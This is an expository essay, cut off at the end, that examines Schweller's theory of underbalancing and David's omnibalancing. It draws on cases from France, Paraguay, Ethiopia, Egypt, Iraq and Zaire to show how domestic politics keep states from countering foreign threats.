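# Underbalancing and the domestic politics that keep states from countering threats

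## Balancing, and when its absence is a failure

Underbalancing is a state's failure to respond adequately to a dangerous rival. The political scientist Randall Schweller set out the idea in a 2004 article and a 2006 book, both titled *Unanswered Threats*, because the leading theory of international politics seemed to make such failures unlikely. That theory, structural realism, starts from the absence of any authority above states and explains their behaviour by the distribution of power among them. Kenneth Waltz gave it its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Its best-known prediction is that when one state grows dangerously strong, others will arm or ally against it. Yet Germany rearmed through the 1930s, marched into the Rhineland and absorbed Austria, and on Schweller's account no other great power moved against it with any urgency.

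Countering a threatening state in this way is called balancing. *Grand Strategy* (2024), an explainer from the American think tank Defense Priorities, separates internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own capabilities, from external balancing, in which it forms alliances. A threatened state can instead choose buck-passing, which means leaving someone else to counter the threat. Bandwagoning means joining the stronger or threatening side. Appeasement means making concessions to a rival, either to satisfy it or to put off a conflict. Half measures do count as balancing, but on too small a scale. Luke Herrington's review of Schweller's book in E-International Relations gives the example of Britain, which strengthened its air force and anti-aircraft defences against bombing raids while avoiding new alliances. French policy in the same years combined, in Schweller's words, "elements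 of balancing, buck-passing, bandwagoning, and appeasement".

How much the 1930s count against Waltz's theory depends on what one thinks it predicts. Waltz's *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) lists Hitler's Germany, along with Napoleon and Louis XIV, among its illustrations of balancing. Schweller uses Germany as a leading case of states not balancing. Both can be right, because they are looking at different years. In 1936 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States had formed no coalition against Germany, but by the end of 1941 they were fighting it together. Waltz held that a disrupted balance will one day return, but that his theory cannot predict when. He also held that states are free to ignore the pressures on them but face consequences if they do, and he pointed to the many weaker states in the literature that neglected their security and were invaded or dismembered.

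Schweller (2004), in *Unanswered Threats*, holds structural realism to a stricter standard, taking it to predict that states are coherent actors that balance when a dangerous threat confronts them. The 1930s are strong evidence against that version but much weaker evidence against Waltz's own, because he said in 1979 that a theory of the system cannot tell us "just how, and how effectively, the units of a system will respond". He left that question to theories about how governments behave. Underbalancing is better understood as a name for part of what Waltz left unexplained than as a refutation of him. Still, he left a lot unexplained, and a theory that is right about 1941 but offers nothing definite about 1936 would have been of little use to people in 1936.

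Neoclassical realism tries to fill this gap. Rose (1998), in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy*, coined the name in a review of five books, one of them by Schweller. Neoclassical realists agree with other realists that a country's relative material power sets the broad limits of its foreign policy. They add that power affects policy indirectly, because leaders act on their perceptions of it and cannot always extract the money and men they want from their societies. Two countries with similar resources but different political institutions may therefore act differently under the same pressure. Rose contrasted this school with two simpler alternatives. Theories that look only at domestic politics have trouble explaining why very different states often behave alike in similar situations, while theories that look only at the international system have trouble explaining why states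 in similar situations often behave differently.

### What has to be true before restraint counts as underbalancing

Schweller's loose definition of underbalancing covers states that fail to recognize a danger, states that recognize it and do nothing, and states that respond in "paltry and imprudent ways". R. McKay Stangler, in E-International Relations' *Review* of the book, quotes Schweller as saying that failing to recognize the danger is the least typical of the three and the paltry response is the most typical. Schweller's strict definition adds conditions that each exclude many cases. The state must fail to balance, or balance inefficiently, against a "dangerous and unappeasable aggressor", and its own efforts must be "essential to deter or defeat" that aggressor.

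The aggressor has to be dangerous, not just strong, because a rich and well-armed state that wants little from its neighbours gives them no reason to arm. Waltz held that states balance against power. Stephen Walt, another realist, argued that they balance against threats, which depend on a neighbour's proximity, offensive forces and apparent intentions as well as its size. Schweller's wording here is closer to Walt's. He sorts rising powers by how much they want and how much risk they will take to get it. In his scheme, Khrushchev's Soviet Union had limited aims but was prone to taking risks, while Mao's China had revolutionary aims but was more cautious.

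The rival also has to be unappeasable, meaning that no concession the threatened state could reasonably make would satisfy it. This is the most important condition. If a rival wants one province and will then stop, a bargain over the province may require far less sacrifice than an arms race, and a government that strikes the bargain has not failed. But if the rival wants the whole continent, gaining the province only makes it stronger. Schweller warns that underestimating a revolutionary power lets it make further gains, while treating a power with limited aims as revolutionary can turn it into an enemy. Whether a policy of the 1930s was underbalancing thus depends on Hitler's real aims, which ministers at the time had to guess. Stangler complains that hindsight makes this judgment too easy.

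The last condition is that the state's own effort was needed. When German troops entered Denmark in April 1940, no army that Denmark could have raised would have changed the outcome, so Danish unpreparedness was not underbalancing. France's effort was needed, because any land war in western Europe would depend on the French army. The condition also separates underbalancing from successful buck-passing, in which a state saves money by leaving the balancing to a stronger ally that then does it.

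"Essential" is harder to apply when several states face the same aggressor, as is usually the case. Suppose four states are under threat and any three together could stop the aggressor. No single state is essential, so if all four hold back and the aggressor wins, by the letter of the definition nobody underbalanced. One could fix this by judging the possible coalition instead of each member, but Schweller's theory is about decisions inside a single state, and a coalition may have failed for reasons unrelated to any member's domestic politics. Waltz raises the same difficulty when he writes that weak and divided states may find it impossible to combine against a dominant one even under ample provocation. He thought this had long been true of the Western Hemisphere.

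Schweller's two small-power cases fit the conditions better. When Paraguay went to war against Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s, these neighbours were the only states in a position to check it, and both were much larger. Schweller argues that they had armed so poorly that Paraguay might have beaten them one after the other if its diplomacy and generalship had been less inept.

States can also overbalance, which Stangler summarizes as mistakenly treating a harmless state as an aggressor. Germany's fear before the First World War that the British navy would attack without warning is a plausible example. Schweller says the irrationality of this fear "cannot be overstated". The example is imperfect, though, because Britain was a real naval power and German shipbuilding did much to make it hostile, so the fear was partly self-fulfilling.

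In nonbalancing, a state declines to counter a stronger one and is right to do so. Britain did this as the United States overtook it. In a 1901 treaty, it gave up its claim to an equal share in any canal across Central America, and it built no alliance to contain American power. The concessions satisfied Washington and left Britain free to deal with Germany. Appeasement in 1938 was also an attempt by a declining power to avoid conflict by making concessions to a rising one, but those concessions did not satisfy Germany.

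### The United States after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States with no rival of comparable strength, and for years afterwards no coalition formed against it. Schweller's introduction lists this as an example of an unanswered threat, but the passage that defines underbalancing appears to exclude it. He writes there that one state can be so powerful that "a harmony of interests can exist" between it and the other great powers. They do not balance because they are too weak and, "more important", because they see their own well-being as tied to the leader's.

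Both statements can be true only if "underbalancing" means something different in each. The first fits the loose sense of the word. G. John Ikenberry, whose praise appears on Princeton University Press' page for *Unanswered Threats*, describes the subject as the failure to form alliances or build arms against "threatening accumulations of power". If American primacy counts as such an accumulation, the 1990s are among the largest cases on record, since nearly every major state underbalanced.

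Accepting that reading creates two problems for Schweller. The first is that the strict conditions rarely occur together in one country. The United States protected Germany and Japan and stationed troops there by agreement, so it would be odd to call it an unappeasable aggressor toward them. Iraq and Serbia, which American aircraft bombed, had good reason to consider it dangerous, but neither could have deterred it on its own. That leaves very few states, chiefly Russia and China, that were both threatened and strong enough to matter.

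The other problem is that Schweller attributes underbalancing to domestic division, but the states that did not balance in the 1990s included both orderly Japan and disorderly Russia. A cause that varies so much from country to country is a poor explanation for a uniform outcome. Rose found this weakness in purely domestic theories, and it suggests looking for something the countries had in common.

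Waltz argued that enough great powers survived earlier great wars to build a new balance quickly, but that too few remained after the Cold War. The United States was also working to stop a new balance from forming. It kept about 100,000 troops in Europe and as many in East Asia, and Waltz thought it had suppressed balancing outright in Europe. He quotes a senior European diplomat on why the Europeans accepted this, "We can agree on U.S. leadership, but not on one of our own." Waltz still expected the balance to return, "not today but tomorrow," because even a well-behaved dominant power leaves others anxious about what it will do next. He named China, Japan, a European coalition and, in a more distant future, Russia as the powers that might restore it. A quarter of a century later, his forecast has proved about half true. China has armed on the scale of a great power, while Japan and most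 of Europe remain American allies. Because Waltz gave no date, it is hard to say what would have counted against his forecast.

Under the strict definition, however, most of this was nonbalancing, and domestic weakness is not needed to explain it. Schweller then loses his most conspicuous recent example, which somewhat weakens his claim that underbalancing is common. Herrington also objects that a balance of power is usually supposed to prevent a hegemon, a state that dominates all the rest, so a theory of balancing that simply exempts an existing hegemon leaves out the interesting question of how it arose. He suggests that underbalancing might help explain this. It might, but the American case is weak evidence, because the United States became the only superpower when its rival collapsed, not because other states did nothing as it rose.

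A more serious problem is that Schweller exempts states that perceive their well-being as tied to the leading power's, and a government can be wrong about that. Some French and British conservatives in the 1930s saw Nazi Germany as a useful barrier against communism, but that belief would not excuse them from the charge of underbalancing. The exemption works only if the harmony of interests is real. Judging that requires knowing the other side's intentions, the same requirement that made "unappeasable" so hard to apply.

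With that correction, the strict reading is better. For the American allies the harmony was real enough, since they were safe and prosperous and the United States did not try to conquer them. Russia fits the exemption less well, because by the late 1990s many Russians regarded the eastward growth of NATO, the American-led alliance, as a danger and a broken promise. American primacy as a whole is therefore a poor example of underbalancing, though one country's response to it may still be a good example.

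Scholars have offered four main explanations for why a state that meets the conditions still responds weakly. Schweller's is political division: policymakers disagree about the threat, factions split the leadership, social groups will not share the burden, or the government is too insecure to demand sacrifices. Another is that rulers fear rivals at home more than foreign powers, and spend money and choose allies to guard against those rivals. A third is that particular groups profit when the state does not respond, and have the influence to keep it that way. The last is that governments hold back on purpose, because they expect another state to counter the threat or because they want to gain time.

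## Schweller's theory that divided states respond too weakly

In Schweller's explanation, a government has to tax, borrow or conscript before it can arm, and the people who would bear the burden may resist or vote the government out. He therefore describes the decision to check a stronger power as "very much a political act made by political actors". He thinks balance-of-power theorists overlook mobilization, the process of turning wealth and people into usable force, and count a country's wealth and population as if they were already military power. He calls the bargaining over mobilization "the politics of extraction".

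Countering a threat burdens some groups more than others. A tax on land hurts different people from a tax on bread. Borrowing lets a government postpone the dispute over who pays, but only if lenders expect the government to survive. Conscription takes workers away from farms and factories and teaches men to use weapons, which is a concern if the government doubts their loyalty. In 1913 the Prussian war minister, Josias von Heeringen, resisted part of the army expansion that the general staff wanted, partly because the new officers could not all come from the classes on which the monarchy relied. Alliances cost less money, but they also cause conflict at home, because a treaty with a foreign power pleases some parties and appals others.

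Taiwan is a recent example of domestic politics weakening a state's response to a threat. It has faced the same adversary since 1949, yet Templeman (2015), in *Threats, Alliances, and Electorates*, found that its defence spending had fallen on balance while China was rapidly modernizing its forces. Templeman blames domestic politics, including efforts by political elites to shift the burden of defence onto the United States, and concludes that the effect of democratization had "swamped the external threat effect". This supports Schweller's general claim that domestic politics can outweigh an external threat. It gives weaker support to his claim about division, because a united electorate may also prefer spending on pensions to spending on defence, especially if it has a strong ally.

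Economic history offers better support for the part about division. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that powerful, centralized states that controlled a large share of national income appeared in Europe only after 1500 because money had become more important for winning wars. In their model, cohesive states respond by investing in the power to tax. Divided states drop out of the competition because a ruler who must first overcome resistance at home gains too little from trying. Schweller calls underbalancing a folly, but the ruler of a divided state in this model is choosing the best option available, though the result may still be a disaster for the country.

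### Willingness and ability

Schweller's theory has four variables. Elite consensus and elite cohesion mainly affect whether leaders are willing to balance, while social cohesion and government vulnerability affect whether they can raise the resources to do it.

Elite consensus is agreement among policymakers that a threat exists, how serious it is and what to do about it. Ministers may all accept that a neighbour is arming, but some may think another neighbour is more dangerous. Even if they agree on the danger, they may disagree about whether to meet it with ships or a treaty. These disagreements delay a response while the rival keeps arming.

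Agreement alone is not enough, however, because leaders can also agree that there is little to worry about. Paul (2024), in *The Sino-Indian Rivalry and Balance of Power Theory*, attributes India's restraint toward China to a view among Indian elites that China, unlike Pakistan, does not threaten India's existence. India has built up arms and made limited alignments, but it has avoided military alliances and has not tried to match China's forces. This policy is underbalancing only if the elites are wrong about China, and in that case division does not explain it. Schweller says that consensus is not "a sufficient condition for appropriate balancing behavior". Consensus in his theory makes sense only as agreement that the threat is grave and on what to do about it.

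Elite cohesion is the degree to which the political leadership is free of lasting internal divisions. Leaders may be divided by party, religion, ideology or culture, or by the different interests of government departments. Two factions that agree about a foreign threat can still fail to act together if each cares more about beating the other. Stangler lists five problems that Schweller traces to such divisions: leaders fight each other for power at home, opportunists use foreign policy to win office, factions rank foreign threats differently, they disagree about which allies to seek, and they send resources to the periphery. In the worst case, some politicians collaborate with the enemy to advance their own plans.

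This list overlaps with elite consensus, since factions that rank threats differently also disagree about the threat. One could try to distinguish the two by asking whether the same people oppose each other on every subject. If they do, the problem is cohesion, and better intelligence about the rival will not solve it. New evidence might bring them together if they disagree only about the threat.

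Social cohesion is how far a society's groups accept common institutions and will make sacrifices together. Schweller expects a society that sees itself as one group in jeopardy to unite against an enemy. He expects a fragmented society to underreact, because people may be more loyal to their ethnic group or class than to the state. In extreme cases, he thinks, fragmentation can lead to surrender or civil war. An outside enemy may unite only countries that were already fairly united, so his theory is a useful correction to the common belief that outside enemies unite countries in general.

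Government vulnerability is how likely voters, officers or rebels are to remove the government or regime. In a democracy, a prime minister with a thin majority will hesitate to raise taxes or extend conscription. Schweller also expects democracies to balance more slowly because they have many veto players, people or institutions whose consent a policy needs. A dictator may prefer to spend money on police rather than a large army, which can overthrow him.

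Vulnerability may not always make governments cautious, since an unpopular government may start a foreign quarrel in the hope of rallying the public. Vulnerability leads to underbalancing only if weak governments usually fear the taxes and the draft more than they hope to gain from such a quarrel. That seems plausible for an expensive, long-term arms programme but less so for a brief crisis.

### How the variables work together

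Schweller arranges the four variables into five causal schemes, each a different route from weakness at home to a weak response abroad. Stangler's review spells out only the third, in which a fragmented society and a vulnerable regime face the possible disintegration of the state. A ruler in that position has reason to do little, because new taxes may drive a province to secede and troops raised there may join the rebels. The theory has to limit the routes, because four variables that can each be high or low give sixteen combinations, and a theory that allowed any outcome from any combination would predict nothing.

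One of Schweller's illustrations of the schemes fits poorly with a theory of division. Stalin had destroyed every rival faction by 1941, yet he disregarded repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade. Schweller's explanation is that leaders who badly want to avoid war "tend to process information in ways that make war appear far less likely". He may well be right, but this explanation is psychological, and none of the four variables measures leaders' psychology. The Soviet Union had also been arming on an enormous scale, so its failure in June 1941 was mostly a failure to heed warnings rather than a failure to mobilize.

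Suppose a republic's larger neighbour has doubled its army in five years. The republic spends 2 percent of its national income on defence, and its general staff calculates that holding the border will require 4 percent and two years of compulsory service. The foreign minister believes the neighbour wants only one disputed valley, and the cabinet takes two years to conclude that he is wrong. By then every minister accepts the danger, but the government is a coalition of a landowners' party, which wants to pay for the army with a sales tax, and a workers' party, which wants to tax land. Each party would rather have a smaller army than let the other choose the tax.

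Northerners, who make up a third of the population, rioted over the last draft, and the army's southern officers do not want to train them to shoot, so the cabinet drops conscription. It has a majority of three seats, and five landowner deputies threaten to vote against any tax on land. The prime minister therefore asks parliament for 2.6 percent, and parliament agrees. The republic has recognized the threat and increased its defence budget by almost a third, but it still cannot hold the border.

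If the government had a majority of sixty seats and nothing else changed, the cabinet would still lose two years arguing about the valley, the parties would still quarrel over taxes, and the north would still refuse to serve. But the prime minister would no longer need the five landowners. The land tax would pass, the budget would rise to 3.5 percent, and the army would use the money to hire volunteers in place of some of the conscripts it could not raise. The response would be late and somewhat too small, but a neighbour planning an invasion would have to take it seriously.

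If the cabinet had instead recognized the danger at once but kept its majority of three, it would have secured the same 2.6 percent two years earlier. In this example, greater willingness makes the response earlier but not larger, because the thin majority limits what the cabinet can pass. Schweller's division between willingness and ability is also only approximate here. The prime minister never asked for 4 percent because he expected to lose the vote, so his insecurity reduced both what he was willing to propose and what he could obtain.

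### France from 1877 to 1913

The French case tests the theory well because the country and its main rival stay the same while the domestic politics change. Germany had defeated France in 1871 and taken Alsace and part of Lorraine. On Schweller's account, France was too divided to balance effectively against Germany from 1877 to 1898. Its elites fell into at least six groups, including royalists and republicans, Catholics and anticlericals, and supporters and opponents of colonial expansion. Republicans and anticlericals resisted higher defence spending because they feared it would help the Church and the royalists regain their former position. Governments avoided anything that might endanger stability at home and did little while German chancellor Otto von Bismarck built a network of alliances around Germany.

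After 1898, France's royalists lost importance and the republic disestablished the Church. Colonial expansion slowed, and the economy grew quickly. Republican leaders could now strengthen the army without strengthening their enemies at home, and they had more money to spend on it. Schweller argues that France then balanced more sensibly, much as structural realists would expect.

The mechanism is convincing, but the dates are a problem. France's most important step against Germany before 1914 was its alliance with Russia, which the two governments negotiated from 1891 and brought into force in January 1894, when France was still in Schweller's divided period. German policy, however, had changed. Bismarck had kept Russia tied to Germany by treaty, and after his fall in 1890 his successors let the treaty lapse. Before that, even a fully united France would have had trouble getting the alliance.

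The later period has the opposite problem. In 1905, when France was supposedly coherent, its parliament cut military service from three years to two, and it restored the third year only in 1913. It is also odd to start the period of coherence in 1898, when the French were bitterly divided over Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish officer whom the army had wrongly convicted of treason. The affair eventually weakened the royalists and the Church, so it may have helped make France more coherent later.

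Germany also became more threatening after 1898. It built a large battle fleet and provoked crises with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. A structural realist could say that France balanced more because it had more to fear and, once the fleet had alarmed Britain, better potential allies. Because the foreign threat changed too, the comparison cannot show how much of the change in France's balancing came from French politics.

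Schweller's theory explains French policy on the army better than on alliances. It gives a good reason why republicans who feared Germany might still hesitate to strengthen an officer corps they distrusted. One would expect a theory of domestic division to explain internal balancing best, because a government can decide on that by itself, while external balancing needs a partner, which unity in Paris could not supply.

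### Paraguay and its divided neighbours

In the War of the Triple Alliance (1864–1870), the small state of Paraguay threatened larger neighbors, the reverse of the usual pattern. Paraguay had what Schweller calls "extraordinary cohesiveness", and its ruler, Francisco Solano López, commanded an army that the combined forces of Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay could not at first match. Schweller explains this by his third scheme. He argues that Brazil and Argentina were fragmented societies with insecure governments and could not turn their resources into armies.

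López attacked Brazil at the end of 1864, after Brazil had invaded Uruguay, which he wanted to preserve as a buffer state. In April 1865 he attacked Argentina as well. Buenos Aires had been separated from the rest of Argentina for most of the 1850s, and Schweller says that López made the "critical mistake" of thinking the country was still as divided. By 1 May Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay had signed a treaty of alliance against him. The war lasted until 1870, when Brazilian troops killed López, and it left Paraguay devastated.

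There is good evidence that mobilization strained Paraguay's opponents in the way Schweller describes. In November 1866, conscripts bound for the front mutinied in the Argentine city of Mendoza. The revolt spread through the western provinces, and the government had to bring troops back from Paraguay to suppress it. Brazil, a slaveholding empire, ran so short of soldiers that in the same month it began freeing state-owned slaves who would serve. Neither government could raise an army without disturbing its country's social order.

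But division may not explain why they were unprepared in 1864. Brazil and Argentina were old rivals, and each had reason to worry more about the other than about Paraguay. López had ruled only since 1862, so they had little time to learn what he wanted. They may have kept small armies because they did not expect the attack, a mistake that a united state can also make. Division also did not stop them from forming an alliance within weeks of the invasion of Argentina and fighting a very costly war for five years. The case is better evidence that division makes mobilization slow and difficult than that it prevents balancing.

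### Whether coherence is an advantage

The most serious objection to the theory is that the most coherent states in Schweller's book expanded recklessly, while France, a more loosely organized democracy, balanced fairly sensibly after 1898 by his own account. Paraguay ruined itself by attacking Brazil and Argentina, and the fascist states of the 1930s, which Schweller treats as the best examples of mobilization, went to war with most of the world and lost. If unity leads to such disasters, a government might reasonably prefer some division.

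Schweller could answer that his theory explains which states can mobilize, not which ones act prudently. This is nearly a complete answer for social cohesion and government vulnerability, because those variables concern how much a government can get from its people. López got a great deal, even if he then wasted it. Herrington adds that Paraguay was not really trying to balance, since it mostly wanted "a place in the sun". Its defeat is therefore weak evidence about how coherent states handle real threats, and Herrington thinks Schweller should have concentrated on Brazil and Argentina.

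The answer is much weaker for elite consensus and elite cohesion, because those variables concern what leaders are willing to do. In Paraguay, elite unity meant that nobody could correct López when he misjudged Argentina. An opposition with some influence might have slowed Paraguay's rearmament, but it might also have stopped the invasion. Unity among leaders makes a state act faster on whatever they believe, so it helps against a threat only when they have judged the threat correctly. Schweller's theory can predict that a united elite will respond strongly, but not whether its judgment of the threat will be correct.

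Coherence and aggression may be inseparable. Schweller thinks a "national will to amass power" is important for balancing. One way to create it, he says, quoting the American journalist Walter Lippmann, is by "inciting the people to paroxysms of hatred and to utopian dreams". A government that has mobilized its people in this way will find it hard to stop at defence. Stangler reasonably asks whether this kind of national will is a good measure of success in balancing, though Schweller is not recommending fascism. Richard Rosecrance, in a review quoted on Princeton University Press's page for the book, concludes that domestic politics can upset realist predictions through either "hyper-aggression or hypo-assertion". If he is right, we can expect a coherent state to avoid some kinds of weakness, but we can't tell from its coherence whether it will balance or attack.

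Schweller also cannot set prudence aside altogether, because the book's first chapter is called *Prudence in Managing Changes in the Balance of Power* and his loose definition of underbalancing includes "imprudent" responses. His theory fits the case of a divided parliament that will fund only a small army, but it does little to explain a large army built for the wrong war, which is also imprudent.

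The democracies are less of a difficulty for Schweller than the objection suggests, because a state can be coherent in his sense without being a dictatorship. From May 1940 Britain had a government of all the main parties, most people accepted conscription and very high taxes, and no faction was close to taking power. By all four measures it was highly coherent. Yet members of parliament could still attack Churchill's conduct of the war, and in July 1942 they forced a vote of no confidence, which he won easily. Britain had the unity to mobilize and some means of correcting its leaders. But the danger produced that unity, and only after the war had begun, whereas in Schweller's theory coherence comes first and produces the response to danger.

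## Rulers who fear rivals at home more than foreign powers

Schweller counts a weak response to a foreign enemy as a failure because it leaves the country in danger. The ruler may not see it that way if his own officers are more likely to kill him than a neighbour's army is, because a weak army then helps to protect him.

The political scientist Steven David based a theory on the possibility that rulers fear rivals at home more than foreign powers in his 1991 article "Explaining Third World Alignment". He defined the Third World as every country except the Soviet Union, China, the European states and six others, including the United States and Japan. He counted at least 183 successful coups and at least 174 failed ones there between 1945 and mid-1985. Foreigners played a significant part in only about a tenth of the total. A theory limited to threats from other states therefore leaves out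 what many of these rulers had most reason to fear.

### How omnibalancing works

In David's theory, the ruler chooses the state's alignments, and he wants above all to stay in power. He works out who is most likely to remove him, whether a general, a rebel movement or an invading army, and looks for the outside power that could best help him against that threat. Miller (2002), in *Sources of Inter-State Alignments*, quotes David as describing this as the power "most likely to do whatever necessary to keep them in power". That power may be unfriendly to the ruler's country. It may even be arming his opponents, in which case aligning with it makes their supplier his. David called this omnibalancing because the ruler tries to counter all the threats to himself, including domestic ones.

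The result resembles bandwagoning if one looks only at the two states. Miller thinks that label hides the ruler's motive, because the ruler is still balancing, but against people at home. David writes that leaders may "protect themselves at the expense of promoting the long-term security of the state".

David limited the theory to places where leaders are weak and illegitimate and the stakes of domestic politics are very high. In such places, a ruler who loses a coup may be shot, rather than returning to parliament as a British prime minister can after losing an election. Richard Harknett and Jeffrey VanDenBerg, who refined the theory, specified the conditions as competing national loyalties, a leadership without legitimacy, and a state that controls most of the country's wealth. In such a state, a ruler who loses office usually loses his income too. They also pointed out that rulers sometimes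 appease their domestic rivals instead of fighting them.

### Ethiopia and Egypt

In 1974 a military junta known as the Derg overthrew Ethiopia's emperor, Haile Selassie, a close ally of the United States. It inherited a long rebellion in Eritrea, and other ethnic groups soon revolted. According to War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, the Derg kept taking American arms, in reduced quantities, while asking the Soviet Union for more. The Soviet Union was then the main patron of neighbouring Somalia, which wanted to annex the Ogaden region of southeastern Ethiopia.

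Mengistu Haile Mariam took control of the Derg in February 1977, and the new Carter administration suspended military aid over human rights abuses. In April the Derg expelled the American military mission. Mengistu went to Moscow in May, and an arms agreement worth roughly $500 million followed. David argues that Mengistu turned to Moscow because he needed weapons to survive the revolts, above all the one in Eritrea, and the Soviet Union was the power willing to supply them. He thought ideology had little to do with it, and noted that specialists of very different political views agreed.

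Somalia invaded Ethiopia in July 1977. According to The Strategy Bridge's *To the Last Bullet*, Somalia's president, Siad Barre, saw Ethiopia's disorder as an opportunity and wrongly believed that the United States was ready to replace the Soviet Union as his supplier. The Soviet Union sided with Ethiopia, which drove the Somalis out by March 1978 with Soviet arms and Cuban troops. MERIP's *Alignments in the Horn* (1987) also describes "a severe setback" for the Eritrean independence movement. Mengistu stayed in power until 1991.

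Waltz's theory could also explain much of this. Taking away Somalia's arms supplier was about the best move Ethiopia could make against it, so a ruler who cared only about foreign enemies would also have had a reason to turn to Moscow. The main evidence for David's explanation is that the Derg was already seeking Soviet arms for the war in Eritrea before Somalia attacked. Mengistu could also switch sides only because Moscow was willing to accept him as an ally. Ogundele, who studied the origins of the Ogaden War, emphasizes that the Soviet Union was beginning to project military power into the region on a large scale.

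Egypt is David's other main case. Its chief foreign enemy was Israel, whose chief supplier was the United States. When Anwar Sadat became president in 1970, Egypt depended on Soviet arms and hosted thousands of Soviet military personnel. He expelled most of them in July 1972, attacked Israel in October 1973 and then moved Egypt toward Washington, signing a peace treaty with Israel in 1979. David argues that Sadat was responding to threats to his rule at home, and that the United States could help him with these better than the Soviet Union could. Riots over bread prices in January 1977 suggest that Sadat was right to worry about the public, although he had changed sides by then.

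The Egyptian case is difficult to interpret because aligning with the United States served both Sadat's interest and Egypt's. The United States was the country most able to get Israel to leave the Sinai peninsula, which it had occupied since 1967. *Switching Sides* (2018), a doctoral thesis on Egypt and Syria, explains the realignment without making domestic rivals a separate cause. Its three variables are the threats leaders perceived, their confidence that another ally was available, and how far a switch would set back their ambitions to change the regional order.

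### Allies as a substitute for taxes

Barnett and Levy (1991), in *Domestic sources of alliances and alignments*, studied Egypt from 1962 to 1973, focusing on the costs of arming. They argue that a government's choice between internal and external balancing depends partly on how secure it is at home and how much its economy can bear. New taxes may provoke unrest, and a bigger military budget gives officers more leverage over the government. Getting weapons from an ally avoids some of these problems. Barnett and Levy cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that military aid lets rulers "bypass bargaining with their subject population".

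The Soviet terms were generous. Egypt lost about 80 percent of its weapons in the 1967 war, and Moscow replaced them free of charge. It sold Egypt other weapons at half price, usually on loans at 2.5 percent interest that Egypt could repay over 10 to 15 years in its own currency. The value of arms transferred to Egypt rose from about $424 million in 1963–66 to about $2.2 billion in 1967–73. Other Arab states gave financial aid. The alliance reduced the domestic cost of arming, but that cost remained substantial, since Egypt's own defence spending rose almost ninefold after 1967 in current dollars.

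Egypt armed heavily in these years and then went to war, so it was not underbalancing. The regime's insecurity affected how Egypt balanced more than whether it did. A vulnerable ruler with a generous patron may counter a foreign threat quite well, while the same ruler without a patron has to choose between new taxes and a small army. If fear of domestic rivals causes underbalancing, it should do so mostly among rulers who lack such a patron.

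The expulsion of the Soviet advisers in 1972 fits this argument less well, because Sadat risked his main source of arms while discontent was rising. Barnett and Levy argue that domestic pressure and Sadat's own beliefs and bargaining style were each necessary for the decision and together sufficient. The pressure included a plan by a group of officers to arrest Sadat and other leaders. The Soviet Union had also become a less attractive supplier because it now wanted hard currency for its weapons. But Sadat's national security adviser, Hafez Ismail, told Barnett in 1991 that the expulsion was meant to show Washington that Sadat was ready to talk, a diplomatic motive that a secure ruler might also have had.

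### Coup-proofing

A ruler who fears his army can also directly weaken or divide it so that it cannot seize power, a practice called coup-proofing. He promotes officers for loyalty, often choosing relatives or men from his home region, and sets up a separate guard force to watch the army. He may forbid large exercises, because troops who have practised moving together could march on the capital, and he may discourage commanders from talking to one another. These measures make a coup harder to organize, but they also make an invasion harder to stop, because both require officers to coordinate and decide quickly.

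Caitlin Talmadge studied this trade-off in *The Dictator's Army* (2015), comparing North Vietnam with South Vietnam and Iraq with Iran during their war of 1980–88. Iraq is a useful case because the same dictator changed his methods during the war. Saddam Hussein had kept tight control over promotions, training and command. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, losing the war became a serious danger to his rule, and he let some units, above all the Republican Guard, train harder and gave their commanders more freedom. In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in about two days. Iraq was also using chemical weapons against an exhausted enemy, so the reforms explain only part of the improvement. Still, the sequence fits the idea that Saddam had been weakening his army on purpose and stopped when a foreign enemy became the greater danger.

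Great powers have made similar choices. Barnett and Levy, following the historian Michael Howard, note that after the Napoleonic wars most of them went back to aristocratic officers and long-serving professional soldiers. One main reason was fear that mass armies could start revolutions. This kind of weakness may not be visible in defence budgets, since a government can spend heavily on tanks and still not let its officers learn to use them together.

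In *United We Stand*, Belkin (2005) argues that a leader at risk of a coup splits the armed forces into rival organizations that check each other, and may then stir up a foreign conflict to help keep them from combining against him. Belkin tests the argument with a statistical study of the Cold War, written with Evan Schofer, and with cases from Syria in the early 1970s and Georgia under Eduard Shevardnadze.

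Belkin's argument can be compatible with the idea that frightened rulers do too little, though the two seem to conflict. A ruler who wants a conflict for domestic reasons would do better to pick an enemy that can keep his officers busy but can't overthrow him. His country could then quarrel with a weak neighbour while neglecting its defences against a strong one. The argument does make it harder to predict what a ruler will do from coup risk alone, because one would also need to know whether he has already divided his army.

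### Where David and Schweller disagree

Schweller also expects insecure governments to respond weakly, but in his theory the government usually wants to protect the country and cannot agree on how to do it or raise the resources. David's ruler may be able to build a better army but not want one. A country can therefore neglect a foreign threat without being fragmented. Even if its people are obedient and its leadership has no open factions, the ruler may damage the army because he fears it might turn against him.

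Stalin, for example, purged thousands of officers in 1937 and 1938, including three of the Soviet Union's five marshals, while Germany was rearming. By Schweller's variables, the leadership would count as cohesive. Miller lists the depleted officer corps among the reasons Stalin needed time when he made his pact with Hitler in 1939. Stalin's suspicions could be treated as a sign of a divided elite, but elite cohesion would then depend on plots that may have existed only in his mind, which would make it very hard to measure. The case is not a clear example of underbalancing, though, because the Soviet Union was also rearming on a large scale.

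Mobutu Sese Seko's Zaire is a better example. Mobutu looked after guard units from his own region and left much of the regular army unpaid. When Rwanda backed a rebellion in eastern Zaire in 1996, his soldiers mostly fled or looted, and the rebels took the capital in May 1997. Rwanda was a far smaller country, so by Schweller's standard this was a terrible failure. Mobutu might have judged it differently, because he had been in power for thirty-one years and a better army might have removed him long before.

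The two theories also suggest different remedies. For Schweller, a ruler who gets rid of his rivals should find it easier to respond to a foreign threat. For David, the effect depends on how the ruler removes them, since purging the officer corps may protect him but weaken the country. Similarly, outside aid can pay for defence against a neighbour or free the ruler to ignore the neighbour and fight his own subjects.

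David's conditions exclude some of the most important cases of underbalancing, such as Britain and France in the 1930s, where prime ministers did not have to fear execution if they lost a vote. But the theory may apply beyond the Third World. Boris Yeltsin, who governed a nuclear power, relied on Western support while facing powerful opponents at home.

### Can regime survival explain anything?

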